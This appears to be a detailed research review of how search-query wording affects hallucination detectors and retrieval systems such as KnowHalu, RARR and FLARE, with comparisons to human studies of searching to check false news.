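Combined queries also have the advantage of retrieving more passages. KnowHalu takes the top two from each search, so combined queries can bring in four per step, while a single query brings in two. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of passages with combined queries, which allows a fairer comparison with single queries.

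| Queries | Most passages per step | Average accuracy, triplets | Average accuracy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-specific, top two | 2 | 60.75 | 65.45 |
| Generic, top two | 2 | 62.15 | 65.55 |
| Combined, top one from each search | 2 | 62.70 | 65.20 |
| Combined, top two from each search | 4 | 66.85 | 69.05 |
| Combined, top three from each search | 6 | 66.70 | 69.70 |
| Combined, top four from each search | 8 | 66.45 | 69.20 |
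| Combined, top five from each search | 10 | 65.75 | 69.80 |

With at most two passages, combined queries did slightly worse than either single form for text. For triplets, they did half a point better than generic queries, well within the margin of error. Nearly all of the improvement came from going from two passages to four. Abstentions followed the same pattern. With text and one passage from each search, KnowHalu left 10.4% of hallucinated answers and 13.0% of correct answers undecided, similar to the rates for the single forms.

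This comparison is a little unfair to combined queries, because both searches may return the same top passage and leave the model with only one. The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of a second query from the benefit of more passages. Testing a single query form with four passages would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. The third and fourth results of a generic search may be worse than the top two of an entity-specific search, in which case searching twice would be the better way to get four passages.

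Extra passages also made KnowHalu accept more false answers. With text, it accepted 24.0% of hallucinated answers with one passage per search, and 26.5%, 27.3%, 27.5% and 28.8% with two, three, four and five. Abstentions on hallucinated answers fell from 10.4% to 4.3% over the same range, so most of the answers it no longer abstained on were wrongly accepted.

### When every query gets the same passages

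HaluEval supplies a passage of background knowledge with each question. In another run, Zhang and colleagues gave KnowHalu this passage instead of search results. The query could no longer affect retrieval, so any remaining difference between the query forms must come from something else.

| Queries | Facts given as | TPR | Undecided, hallucinated | TNR | Undecided, correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
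| Entity-specific | Triplets | 60.7 | 12.8 | 86.6 | 6.1 | 73.65 |
| Entity-specific | Text | 70.3 | 3.5 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 78.40 |
| Generic | Triplets | 67.8 | 8.6 | 83.1 | 8.3 | 75.45 |
| Generic | Text | 72.4 | 4.2 | 85.9 | 5.5 | 79.15 |
| Combined | Triplets | 65.8 | 7.9 | 84.5 | 6.9 | 75.15 |
| Combined | Text | 68.9 | 5.1 | 84.2 | 5.3 | 76.55 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these results as "relatively similar" across query forms, which is true of the averages. The TPR still rose by 7.1 points with triplets when generic queries replaced entity-specific ones, far too much to put down to chance. With text it rose by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance. The changes in both runs, in percentage points, were:

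| Change from entity-specific to generic | TPR, triplets | TPR, text | TNR, triplets | TNR, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Wikipedia search | +8.2 | +4.4 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| With supplied passages | +7.1 | +2.1 | −3.5 | −0.6 |

If the two effects are additive, retrieval accounts for 1.1 of the 8.2 points of TPR with triplets and 2.3 of the 4.4 points with text. Both retrieval estimates have standard errors of about 3 points, so retrieval could have no effect on hallucinated answers or an effect several points larger than estimated. The experiment is too small to separate the two effects precisely, but it does show that contaminated retrieval cannot be the whole explanation, at least with triplets.

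The rest must arise when the model extracts facts from the passages or judges them. Language models have some tendency to agree with a leading question, such as whether Joy Williams wrote the score, which can be answered yes or no. Asking who wrote it requires the model to find a name. The wording may also change what the model checks next, since it writes each query after reading the previous facts.

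Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, give a further hint that extraction matters. They replaced KnowHalu's judge with HHEM, a small classifier that scores whether one text is consistent with another. When HHEM compared the answers directly with HaluEval's passages, it flagged 67.2% of the hallucinated answers and accepted 86.6% of the correct ones. When it used the text that KnowHalu's queries had extracted, it flagged only 54.1% and accepted 93.3%. Since the classifier was the same, something in the extracted text made answers look better supported than they were. The form of the queries may not be the cause, because Zhang, Wang and Meng did not vary it, and a summary that drops the contradicting sentence would have the same effect as one that agrees with a leading question.

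The evidence that retrieval matters is stronger for correct answers. With text and Wikipedia search, the share of correct answers left undecided was 5.2 percentage points higher for generic queries than for entity-specific ones. With supplied passages, the difference was only 1.0 point. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that a correct name helps the search, though their own examples provided no evidence for it.

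The supplied passages also show how much a better search could help. They raised the TNR of the single query forms by 22 to 25 points compared with Wikipedia results, but raised their TPR by only 2 to 4. Even with the relevant evidence, Starling-7B accepted 23% to 27% of the hallucinated answers. Wrong labels may explain some of these errors, but the model's weakness probably explains more. A stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes with the same evidence, so search quality might account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

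Combined queries had no advantage in this run. With text, they were on average 2.6 points less accurate than generic queries and about 1.9 points less accurate than entity-specific ones. This fits the view that combined queries help mainly by adding passages, since a second question about the same passages adds no evidence.

### Larger shifts on news summaries

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on their 1,000 news summaries, using each summary's article as the only source. KnowHalu cut each article into pieces of fewer than 40 words and used a dense retriever to find the three pieces closest to each query.

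| Queries | Facts given as | TPR | TNR | Average accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-specific | Triplets | 80.0 | 45.2 | 62.6 | 0.72 |
| Entity-specific | Text | 67.6 | 61.6 | 64.6 | 0.75 |
| Generic | Triplets | 87.8 | 34.2 | 61.0 | 0.76 |
| Generic | Text | 84.0 | 41.8 | 62.9 | 0.79 |
| Combined | Triplets | 80.2 | 45.4 | 62.8 | 0.73 |
| Combined | Text | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 0.83 |

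The shift was in the same direction as for questions, but much larger with text. Generic queries caught 16.4 percentage points more of the hallucinated summaries and accepted 19.8 points fewer of the correct ones. With 500 summaries of each kind, the standard errors of these differences are about 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain them.

Two features of the setup probably enlarge the shift. First, KnowHalu cannot abstain on this task, because a detail that the article does not support counts as a hallucination. If a generic query fails to find the supporting sentence, KnowHalu therefore flags a correct summary instead of leaving it undecided. Second, it splits summaries into segments of up to 30 words and rejects the whole summary if it rejects any segment. If a correct summary has three segments, each with an independent 85% chance of passing, it passes 61% of the time. If each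 segment's chance falls to 75%, the summary passes only 42% of the time, a drop as large as the one in the table.

The last column helps to separate skill from strictness. It gives a measure from signal detection theory, d′, which Zhang and colleagues did not report but which follows from their rates:

d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. A detector that guesses at random has a d′ of zero, however often it flags summaries. A higher d′ means that the detector better separates hallucinated summaries from correct ones. The measure assumes that the detector in effect gives each summary a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. It also assumes that the scores are normally distributed in both groups, with equal spread.

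All six values lie between 0.72 and 0.83, with standard errors of about 0.08. Generic queries therefore made KnowHalu stricter but not noticeably better at telling the two kinds of summary apart. Keeping entity-specific queries and telling the judge to require more evidence could produce much the same trade-off, but the experiment didn't test this.

The number of passages matters here too. Combined queries with two passages from each search, at most four in total, averaged 62.4% with triplets and 65.0% with text. Entity-specific queries with three passages averaged 62.6% and 64.6%. With roughly equal amounts of text, adding the second query again improved the average little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues also found a higher TPR with fewer passages, which they explain by saying that less text offers less support for a claim.

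### Reruns and newer models

Besides testing HHEM, Zhang, Wang and Meng reran the original KnowHalu with Starling-7B on 1,000 HaluEval questions. Average accuracy was 75.25% with triplets and 76.85% with text, which they compared with the 75.45% and 79.15% that generic queries had reached with supplied passages. They attribute the small differences to cutting the test set from 10,000 samples to 1,000, but the original experiment also used 1,000 questions.

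Their figures are much closer to the original results for combined queries. With text, the rerun had a TPR of 69.5% and a TNR of 84.2%, against 68.9% and 84.2% in the original. With triplets, it had 66.0% and 84.5%, against 65.8% and 84.5%. They probably ran combined queries on the same or nearly the same questions and compared the results with the wrong row. If so, the rerun confirms that the code gives stable results, but it gives little evidence about results on new questions. The rerun did not compare query forms.

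No one appears to have published a repeat of that comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues compared query forms only with Starling-7B, and their other results suggest that the model matters a great deal. With combined queries, text and Wikipedia search, GPT-3.5 flagged 77.3% of the hallucinated answers and accepted 53.2% of the correct ones, while Starling-7B flagged 68.2% and accepted 69.9%. Changing the model shifted the balance between these two rates more than changing the query had. GPT-3.5 also did better with triplets than with text, the reverse of Starling-7B.

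The nearest recent parallel is a fact-checking study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), which checked 293 claims with an open model of 9 billion parameters. The simplest method used the claim itself as the only query, so it repeated every doubtful detail. In another method, the model planned up to three verification questions, searched for each and followed up on those still unanswered. The planned questions did not consistently improve accuracy when the system searched small collections built from the annotated evidence. When it searched all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, the simplest method's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and the planned questions did not recover the loss. Because those questions could still repeat a wrong name, the comparison tests planning more than generic wording.

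Their study also shows why an abstention is weak evidence of a failed search. In the small collections, one search using the claim as the query found all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18 it reached a verdict, but an automatic consistency check changed the verdict to "not enough information". One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" as its verdict, which the check then overturned.

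## Using the claim itself as the query: RARR and human searchers

A detector can use the claim itself as the search query, which then contains every doubtful detail. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) compared this with searching by question in *RARR*, two years before KnowHalu. Their program, RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), searches for evidence on a finished text and edits whatever the evidence contradicts. They therefore measured the quality of the edited text, not the number of errors the program caught.

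Researchers have studied the same habit in people, some of whom check a news story by pasting its headline into Google. In both cases the search can return pages that are on topic but repeat the false claim, a failure that the Peking example does not show.

### How RARR checks a passage

RARR first has a language model, Google's PaLM, write questions covering everything in the passage that needs checking. It runs this step three times and pools the questions, because a single run may miss something. It sends each question to Google Search, takes five web pages and cuts them into windows of four sentences. A ranking model then picks the window most relevant to the question.

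RARR then runs an agreement check. PaLM generates the answer to the question implied by the passage and the one implied by the evidence, then checks whether they match. If they differ, PaLM edits the passage. RARR discards edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half of the text.

One worked example in RARR's prompts is a passage about the nasal cycle, which says that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. One query is about how often the nostrils switch and leaves out the false "45 minutes". The search finds an article that gives an average of about two hours, and the edit changes the number. Another query repeats the claim that the nose switches between nostrils as a yes/no question, so RARR's questions are a mixture of generic and entity-specific queries.

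The question about how often the nostrils switch also leaves out the condition "when you sleep". The quoted part of the article does not mention sleep, yet the corrected passage says the nostrils switch about every two hours during sleep. A generic query can omit a condition along with the doubtful detail, and the correction may go beyond the evidence.

### Questions, sentences and whole passages

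Gao and colleagues compared the generated questions with two simpler methods, searching with each sentence of the passage and searching with the whole passage. They scored the results automatically in two ways. For attribution, a separate model estimates how likely it is that each piece of evidence implies a given sentence, takes the highest value, and averages these values over all sentences. Preservation is 1 minus the number of character changes divided by the length of the original, with a minimum of zero. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

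combined = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. The test used 150 passages of each of three kinds: PaLM's answers to factual questions, PaLM's step-by-step reasoning, and conversational replies by LaMDA, another Google model. All scores range from 0 to 100.

| Text | Query | Attribution before editing | Attribution after editing | Preservation | Combined |
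|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Questions | 45.6 | 54.9 | 89.6 | 68.1 |
| Factual answers | Each sentence | 49.1 | 52.1 | 97.0 | 67.8 |
| Factual answers | Whole passage | 45.4 | 47.2 | 98.4 | 63.8 |
| Reasoning | Questions | 37.6 | 45.1 | 89.9 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning | Each sentence | 43.7 | 44.3 | 98.8 | 61.2 |
| Reasoning | Whole passage | 39.4 | 30.3 | 98.8 | 46.4 |
| Conversation | Questions | 18.8 | 29.4 | 80.2 | 43.1 |
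| Conversation | Each sentence | 19.0 | 19.6 | 97.0 | 32.6 |
| Conversation | Whole passage | 19.7 | 20.6 | 96.3 | 34.0 |

Whole passages made poor queries because, according to Gao and colleagues, the evidence they retrieved tended to miss the parts of the text that needed checking. For factual answers and reasoning, sentence queries got about the same combined score as questions.

The combined score also rises when a program changes less of the text, so close scores can come from very different results. RARR changed about 10% of the characters in the reasoning passages and raised attribution by 7.5 points when it used questions, but changed about 1% and raised attribution by 0.6 points when it used sentence queries. If it had attached the evidence from the sentence queries and made no edits, preservation would have been 100 and the combined score 2 × 43.7 × 100 / 143.7, or 60.8, which is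 higher than the 60.0 for questions. The close scores therefore don't show that sentence queries are as good as questions at exposing errors.

Before any editing, sentence queries found evidence that agreed better with the text, by 3.5 points on factual answers and 6.1 on reasoning. Some of this gain must come from correct sentences, since including a correct detail in the query can help the search confirm it, as KnowHalu's results for correct answers suggest. The rest may come from pages that share the text's mistakes. The attribution score cannot distinguish these two sources, because a false sentence also scores well if a web page supports it.

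The methods differed in more than wording. Pooling three sets of questions probably produced more searches than using each sentence as a query, and each search is another chance to find a contradiction. The agreement check also compares two answers to a question, but a sentence used as a query is not a question. The check, rather than the search, may therefore explain some of the missing edits.

The gap in combined scores was largest for conversations, at 10.5 points, but that gap may have a simpler explanation. LaMDA's replies often contain pronouns and refer back to earlier turns. The model that wrote the questions could read those turns, whereas a search for a sentence such as "He moved there in 1962" doesn't identify the person or the place.

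Sentence queries also depended more on Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues removed it from the search results, the combined score on factual answers fell by 3.8 points with question queries and 7.5 with sentence queries. On reasoning, the score fell by 2.4 and 4.5 points. They explain that a sentence works well as a query if web pages contain similar sentences, and PaLM's factual answers often read like Wikipedia.

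### Evidence that echoes the claim

Gao and colleagues warn that using a sentence as the query may encourage confirmation bias. Their example is the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." Searching for the sentence returned an article that also ranked California first. Searching for the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

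The example is awkward because the original sentence was right. California has long grown several times as many peaches as South Carolina. The sentence query found a page that repeated the claim, but the claim was true, and the neutral question led to an article that would have introduced an error. Gao and colleagues use the case to point out that evidence can be unreliable or out of date, which applies here to the evidence they preferred. They do not report how often either kind of query found a page that repeated a real mistake.

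RARR also introduced an error into a passage about *In the Heat of the Night*, a television drama that ran on NBC. It replaced NBC with MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, because of a page advertising the show on MeTV. Still, RARR's edits probably did more good than harm on factual answers. When PaLM extracted a short answer from each passage, the answer was right about 5% more often with the edited versions than with the originals. There is no such test for sentence queries, so their effect on correctness is unknown.

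### People who search to check the news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five US studies on whether searching helps people recognise false news. Each day they picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites and asked participants whether the central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating served as the correct label.

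In studies 1 and 5, some participants searched before answering and others received no instruction to search. In the other three studies, everyone answered once, searched, and answered again. The last two columns give the change in the share of ratings of "true", in percentage points.

| Study | Articles | False articles | Ratings of false articles | Change for false articles | Change for true articles |
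|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | 13 | 2,275 | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | 33 | 2,020 | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Those of study 2, months later | 33 | 1,964 | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | About COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | 13 | 772 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old | 17 | 1,485 | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five studies. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed to "false or misleading".

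Study 5 also recorded what people typed and what Google returned. About 9% of the queries were the article's exact headline or its web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. A site counted as unreliable if NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scored it below 60 out of 100. Part of the gap arises because searching for a headline tends to find the original article. Excluding that article, the figures were 57% and 18%.

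Queries copied from headlines and addresses still account for only about 27% of all queries that returned an unreliable site. This assumes that 9% of queries were copied and that 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the rest.

A single phrase in a query can matter as much as a whole headline. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Among the queries about this article, 63% of those containing "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered". The word "engineered" expressed the false part of the claim, so this is close to a comparison of entity-specific and generic queries. But participants chose their own words, and the comparison covers only one article.

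The link between bad results and false belief is also a correlation. Participants who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable sites believed false articles more often than those who had not searched, while participants who saw only very reliable sites did not. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search with the article's headline or URL, and they may be easier to mislead for other reasons.

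Two weaknesses affect the main result. In study 5, 62% of the search group dropped out, against 20% of the control group, largely because the browser extension that recorded their results was harder to use. The fact-checkers also disagreed often, with an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Searching had a weaker effect on articles that they agreed were false, so some of the increase in "false belief" concerns stories that professionals found hard to judge.

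By contrast, *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that searching reduced false beliefs on average. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, the average credibility rating that 104 people gave to misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched. One likely reason the results differ is that corrections were easier to find for some claims than for others. The age of the story cannot fully explain the difference, because the effect in study 3 was almost as large months after publication. *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news* (2023), an experiment with 183 students, had a mixed result, with searching better at confirming true stories than at refuting false ones.

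### Phrases that only one side uses

Aslett and colleagues attribute their findings to data voids, which Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, define as searches for which little relevant material exists or the available material is bad. A random string of letters is harmless because no page contains it, just as an invented name that occurs nowhere has no effect in BM25. A phrase is dangerous when it occurs on a few pages, all written by people who make the same claim, because a search engine that gives weight to rare words will favour those pages.

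These gaps can also appear suddenly. After a gunman killed worshippers in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, in November 2017, people who wanted to blame the left-wing movement Antifa posted its name alongside the town's on social media. Few pages about the town existed, so the association soon appeared in search results. *Newsweek* then ran a headline saying that Antifa was responsible "according to far-right media", but the results page cut off the attribution. A detector that uses only the snippets on a results page, as SAFE does, could count such a headline as support for the rumour.

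Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed the searches from study 5 by how many words each query shared with the headline. Of the 765 queries about misleading articles from people who reached a clear verdict, 46.3% came from people who ended up believing the article. Their queries overlapped heavily with the headline and still did in later searches. People who recognised the article as false started with less overlap and reduced it further.

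The reanalysis shows that wording and belief are correlated, but not which causes the other. Someone who already suspects a story may choose more sceptical words. Elsweiler and colleagues then tried to change the wording directly, in an experiment with 200 people and four new articles. One group saw a tip that people who put the query in their own words were far better at spotting fake news. Their search results had an average NewsGuard score of 90.8, and 55.1% of them identified the article as misleading. For people who saw no tip, the figures were 90.4 and 60.0%. Each group had only about 40 people, and there was no sign that the tip changed what they typed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether different wording would have helped. Elsweiler and colleagues also note that they tested only misleading articles, and that using an article's own words may help when the article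 is true.

### Narrow and broad search terms

Randomly assigning the search terms themselves avoids this problem. Leung and Urminsky (2025) did so in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, as part of 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They asked people for their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then for a search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. They tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24.

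They then had 1,658 people search Google with one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the terms they had received, by between 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. For caffeine, a third group searched for both benefits and risks. On a seven-point scale where higher means healthier, people rated caffeine 5.06 on average after searching for benefits, 3.51 after searching for risks and 4.43 after searching for both.

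The wording of the term could have influenced people even without a search. To test this, Leung and Urminsky told 251 people they were seeing results for one of the three caffeine terms, but showed everyone the same page. Beliefs did not differ significantly between the three groups. KnowHalu's run with supplied passages had the same design, but the wording of the query still mattered. The human readers seem to have responded mainly to the results, while the language model also responded to the wording.

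In a later experiment, a custom search engine gave 193 people ten results for their query about caffeine. For half of them, it secretly alternated results for their own query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". This resembles combining queries, but with the number of results held constant, which KnowHalu's main comparison did not ensure. The mixed results moved the average belief from 4.22 to 4.72, and people found them just as useful and relevant. Only asking people to search a second time had not weakened the link between their earlier and later beliefs.

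These experiments measured changes in belief rather than accuracy, and the question of whether caffeine is healthy has no single right answer. Leung and Urminsky write that broader results may not help someone who needs a specific fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, and that a broader search may expose some users to misinformation on topics where it is common. Both limits matter for hallucination detectors, which mostly check specific facts.

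A question such as "Does traction help low back pain?" may favour pages that promote traction. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) asked 22 people four yes/no questions about medical treatments and let them research the answers with web search and a chatbot. For the two treatments that work, the share of correct answers rose to 95% and 100%. For the two that do not, it fell from 64% to 36% and from 59% to 14%. Confidence rose in all four cases. The wording of the questions may not explain the drop, because the study did not compare it with a neutral wording and the web may contain more pages in favour of the two ineffective treatments.

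### Irrelevant results and repeated falsehoods

A query that repeats a false detail can thus fail in two ways. The Peking search returned irrelevant passages, so a careful judge can abstain or ask for another search. The "engineered famine" search returned pages that supported the claim. A judge that relies on those pages will accept the claim, and the text contains no sign of a problem.

Abstention rates can therefore reveal the first problem but not the second. Retrieving more results may help when the first few are irrelevant, but more copies of the same false story only make it look better supported. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality news sites often reuse each other's articles, so ten pages that agree may all come from a single source.

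Search results can repeat a falsehood only if someone has published it. Probably no page says that Joy Williams wrote the music for *Star Wars*, so a search with her name is more likely to return irrelevant pages. The results are more likely to repeat a falsehood when a model has learned a popular mistake from the web, or when other authors have copied a citation that a model made up. KnowHalu's main test could hardly measure this risk, because ChatGPT wrote the false answers for the benchmark and the search covered only Wikipedia.

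Leaving the false detail out of the query can help with both problems if reliable pages on the subject exist. Dropping "engineered" worked because trustworthy sites had written about famine. For a rumour about a town of 500 people, the generic query may find nothing better. A detector can also search only trusted sources, which RARR's design allows. This would remove many repeated falsehoods but leave more claims without relevant evidence, so the detector would abstain on some claims it would otherwise have accepted, whether rightly or wrongly.

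## FLARE: removing only the words the model is unsure of

FLARE (Forward-Looking Active REtrieval augmented generation) tries to remove from a search query only the details that are likely to be false, rather than always keeping or always omitting doubtful ones. To do this, it uses the probability that the model gave each word as it wrote. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE as a way to write better answers, not as a hallucination detector.

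In measurements from 2025 and 2026, a name's probability was only loosely related to its correctness, and the relationship was weakest in long answers.

### Searching with a draft of the next sentence

FLARE writes an answer one sentence at a time. The model first drafts the next sentence without looking anything up. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, FLARE keeps the draft. Otherwise it searches, and the model writes the sentence again with the results in its prompt:

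next sentence = ŝ, if every token in ŝ has probability ≥ θ

next sentence = LM(D, x, y), otherwise

Here ŝ is the draft, x is the user's question, y is the answer so far, and D is the set of documents the search returned.

The simplest query is the draft itself, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this can perpetuate its errors. In their example, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania". Biden attended the University of Delaware, but a search that includes Pennsylvania may return misleading pages. There are many such pages because he held an honorary professorship at Pennsylvania after his vice-presidency.

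FLARE can avoid this in two ways. It can mask the draft by deleting every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β. Or it can have a language model write a question for each run of tokens below β, with that run as the answer. It then searches with every question and interleaves the results. RARR also searches with generated questions, but it writes them for the whole passage.

In three of their four main tests, Jiang and colleagues set θ to 0.8 and β to 0.4. The table applies these values to the Biden sentence, with the simplifying assumptions that each word of "the University of Pennsylvania" has the same probability and that the model is sure of the other words.

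| Probability of the name | Search? | Masked query | Generated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | "Joe Biden attended" | "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" |
| 0.6 | Yes | "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" | None, because nothing is below 0.4 |
| 0.9 | No | – | – |

FLARE works as intended only in the top row. At 0.6, the model is unsure enough for FLARE to search but not to mask the wrong name, so the query contains the whole error. At 0.9, FLARE doesn't search, and the false sentence goes into the answer unchecked. A detector that searches for every claim would check that sentence, but its query would still contain the wrong name.

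In the top row, the masked query "Joe Biden attended" could match pages about summits and funerals, whereas the question specifies that the missing item is a university. If the model were unsure only of "Pennsylvania", the masked query would keep "the University of" and this difference would mostly disappear.

### How much masking helped

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5. The table gives exact-match scores on two datasets, counting answers that agree with the reference wording. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that need two facts from Wikipedia, and ASQA-hint has ambiguous questions with a hint about the ambiguity. For both datasets, the researchers used BM25 to search Wikipedia.

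| Query | 2WikiMultihopQA | ASQA-hint |
|---|---|---|
| Previous sentence | 39.0 | 42.5 |
| Draft of next sentence, unmasked | 48.8 | 45.9 |
| Draft, tokens below 0.2 masked | 49.8 | – |
| Draft, tokens below 0.4 masked | 51.0 | 45.7 |
| Draft, tokens below 0.6 masked | 50.6 | – |
| Generated questions | – | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement came from searching with the draft, even without masking. On 2WikiMultihopQA, replacing the previous sentence with the unmasked draft as the query added 9.8 points, although some drafts must have contained errors. Using more of the earlier text did not help. Queries made of the last 16 or 32 tokens scored about 43, and a query containing everything written so far scored 39.0.

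Masking added at most 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 questions. With so few questions, the gain could be chance. The two rows may also differ in how often FLARE searched. The unmasked row has the same scores, on all four reported measures, as a run that searched after every sentence. The 0.4 row has the same scores as the main run, which searched only when the threshold θ triggered a search. Jiang and colleagues found that searching for more than about 60% of sentences made little difference on this dataset, so the difference in search frequency probably isn't important.

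On ASQA-hint, masked drafts did no better than unmasked ones, though other settings may have differed between those runs. Masked drafts and generated questions also scored about the same on ASQA-hint, and both scored 53.4 for factual consistency on a test of writing summaries from web pages.

These scores measure the quality of the final answers, not detection. Jiang and colleagues did not count how many false drafts triggered a search or how many false names the mask removed. They also did not report results separately for correct and false drafts, whereas KnowHalu's experiment did so for correct and false answers.

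### False names with high probability

FLARE relies on earlier findings that large language models are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities roughly match how often they are right. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested how well token probability separates false names, dates and citations from correct ones. They scored each item by its least probable token, which is similar to FLARE's rule of searching if any token's probability falls below θ.

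One of their measures is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false name looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The other is the share of false names flagged when the threshold also flags 10% of the correct ones.

| Type of answer | AUC, Llama 8B | False names caught | AUC, Llama 70B | False names caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | 0.90 | 75% | 0.81 | 50% |
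| Long factual answers | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 20% | 0.64 | 24% |

If the 70B model writes a long factual text with 100 correct names and 20 false ones, masking at this threshold would affect 6 of the false names and 10 of the correct ones. The true figures may be somewhat better, because a language model with web search labelled the names and made mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues tested this labeller on errors they had planted, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names.

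Results are more favourable for short answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured how widely three small models spread their probability over possible first words of an answer. This spread predicted whether the answer was correct with an average AUC of 0.82, slightly better than generating ten more answers and comparing their meanings. But they do not expect it to catch errors made with high confidence, and they did not test long texts.

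Models make some errors with very high confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again in a different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project. In about 20% of the resulting errors, the first word of the answer had a probability above 0.5 for the basic Mistral model, and above 0.9 for the version trained to follow instructions. FLARE would probably not have searched in the cases above 0.9, even with θ at 0.8.

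A follow-up, *HACK* by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), found high certainty in 9% to 43% of such errors, depending on the model and setup. Both studies used prompts that elicit errors on facts the model has learned, so these rates may not hold for ordinary use or for facts it never learned.

Instruction training appears to be part of the cause. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at wrong answers in which the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 but began with a word from a different answer. In instruction-trained models, the average probability of that first word rose from the smallest model to the largest, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In models without instruction training, it stayed near 0.30 at every size.

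These wrong words cannot have a probability above 0.8, because the correct answer had at least 0.2. With its usual settings, FLARE would search in essentially all of these cases. But their average probabilities in the largest models are above 0.4, so the wrong word would often remain in the query, as in the middle row of the Biden table.

### Half a name in the query

Masking one token at a time can also split a name. Yeom and colleagues found that a model is typically unsure at one or two tokens and nearly certain of those that follow. If it gives "Igor" a low probability and then "Maslennikov" a high one, FLARE deletes the common first name and keeps the rare surname. Because BM25 gives rare words the most weight, the mask would remove the less harmful part of the name.

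The reverse can happen when a wrong name starts like the right one, such as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". In the largest models that Yeom and colleagues tested, uncertainty at the second token was much higher when the error began there. Masking "Levine" would leave only "Adam", which does little harm.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which FLARE searches for the wrong person. The question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The director is Xawery Żuławski, but the model named Igor Maslennikov, a real Soviet film director, and then invented a mother for him. FLARE detected the model's uncertainty and ran a search, but its query was just "Igor Maslennikov". The search returned irrelevant pages, and the final answer was "unknown". FLARE probably masked the doubtful words about the mother and kept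 the confident error about the director.

Min and colleagues also ran FLARE on newer models, with 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. With three sizes of the open model OLMo 2, FLARE scored higher than answering without search in only two of six comparisons, and always lower than a single search with the user's question. With GPT-4.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, the exact-match score was 54.7 without search, 60.0 with one search and 49.8 with FLARE. In the original test with GPT-3.5, FLARE had scored 51.0 and one search 39.4. Min and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, blame unreliable confidence, but their results do not separate its effect from that of FLARE's other parts.

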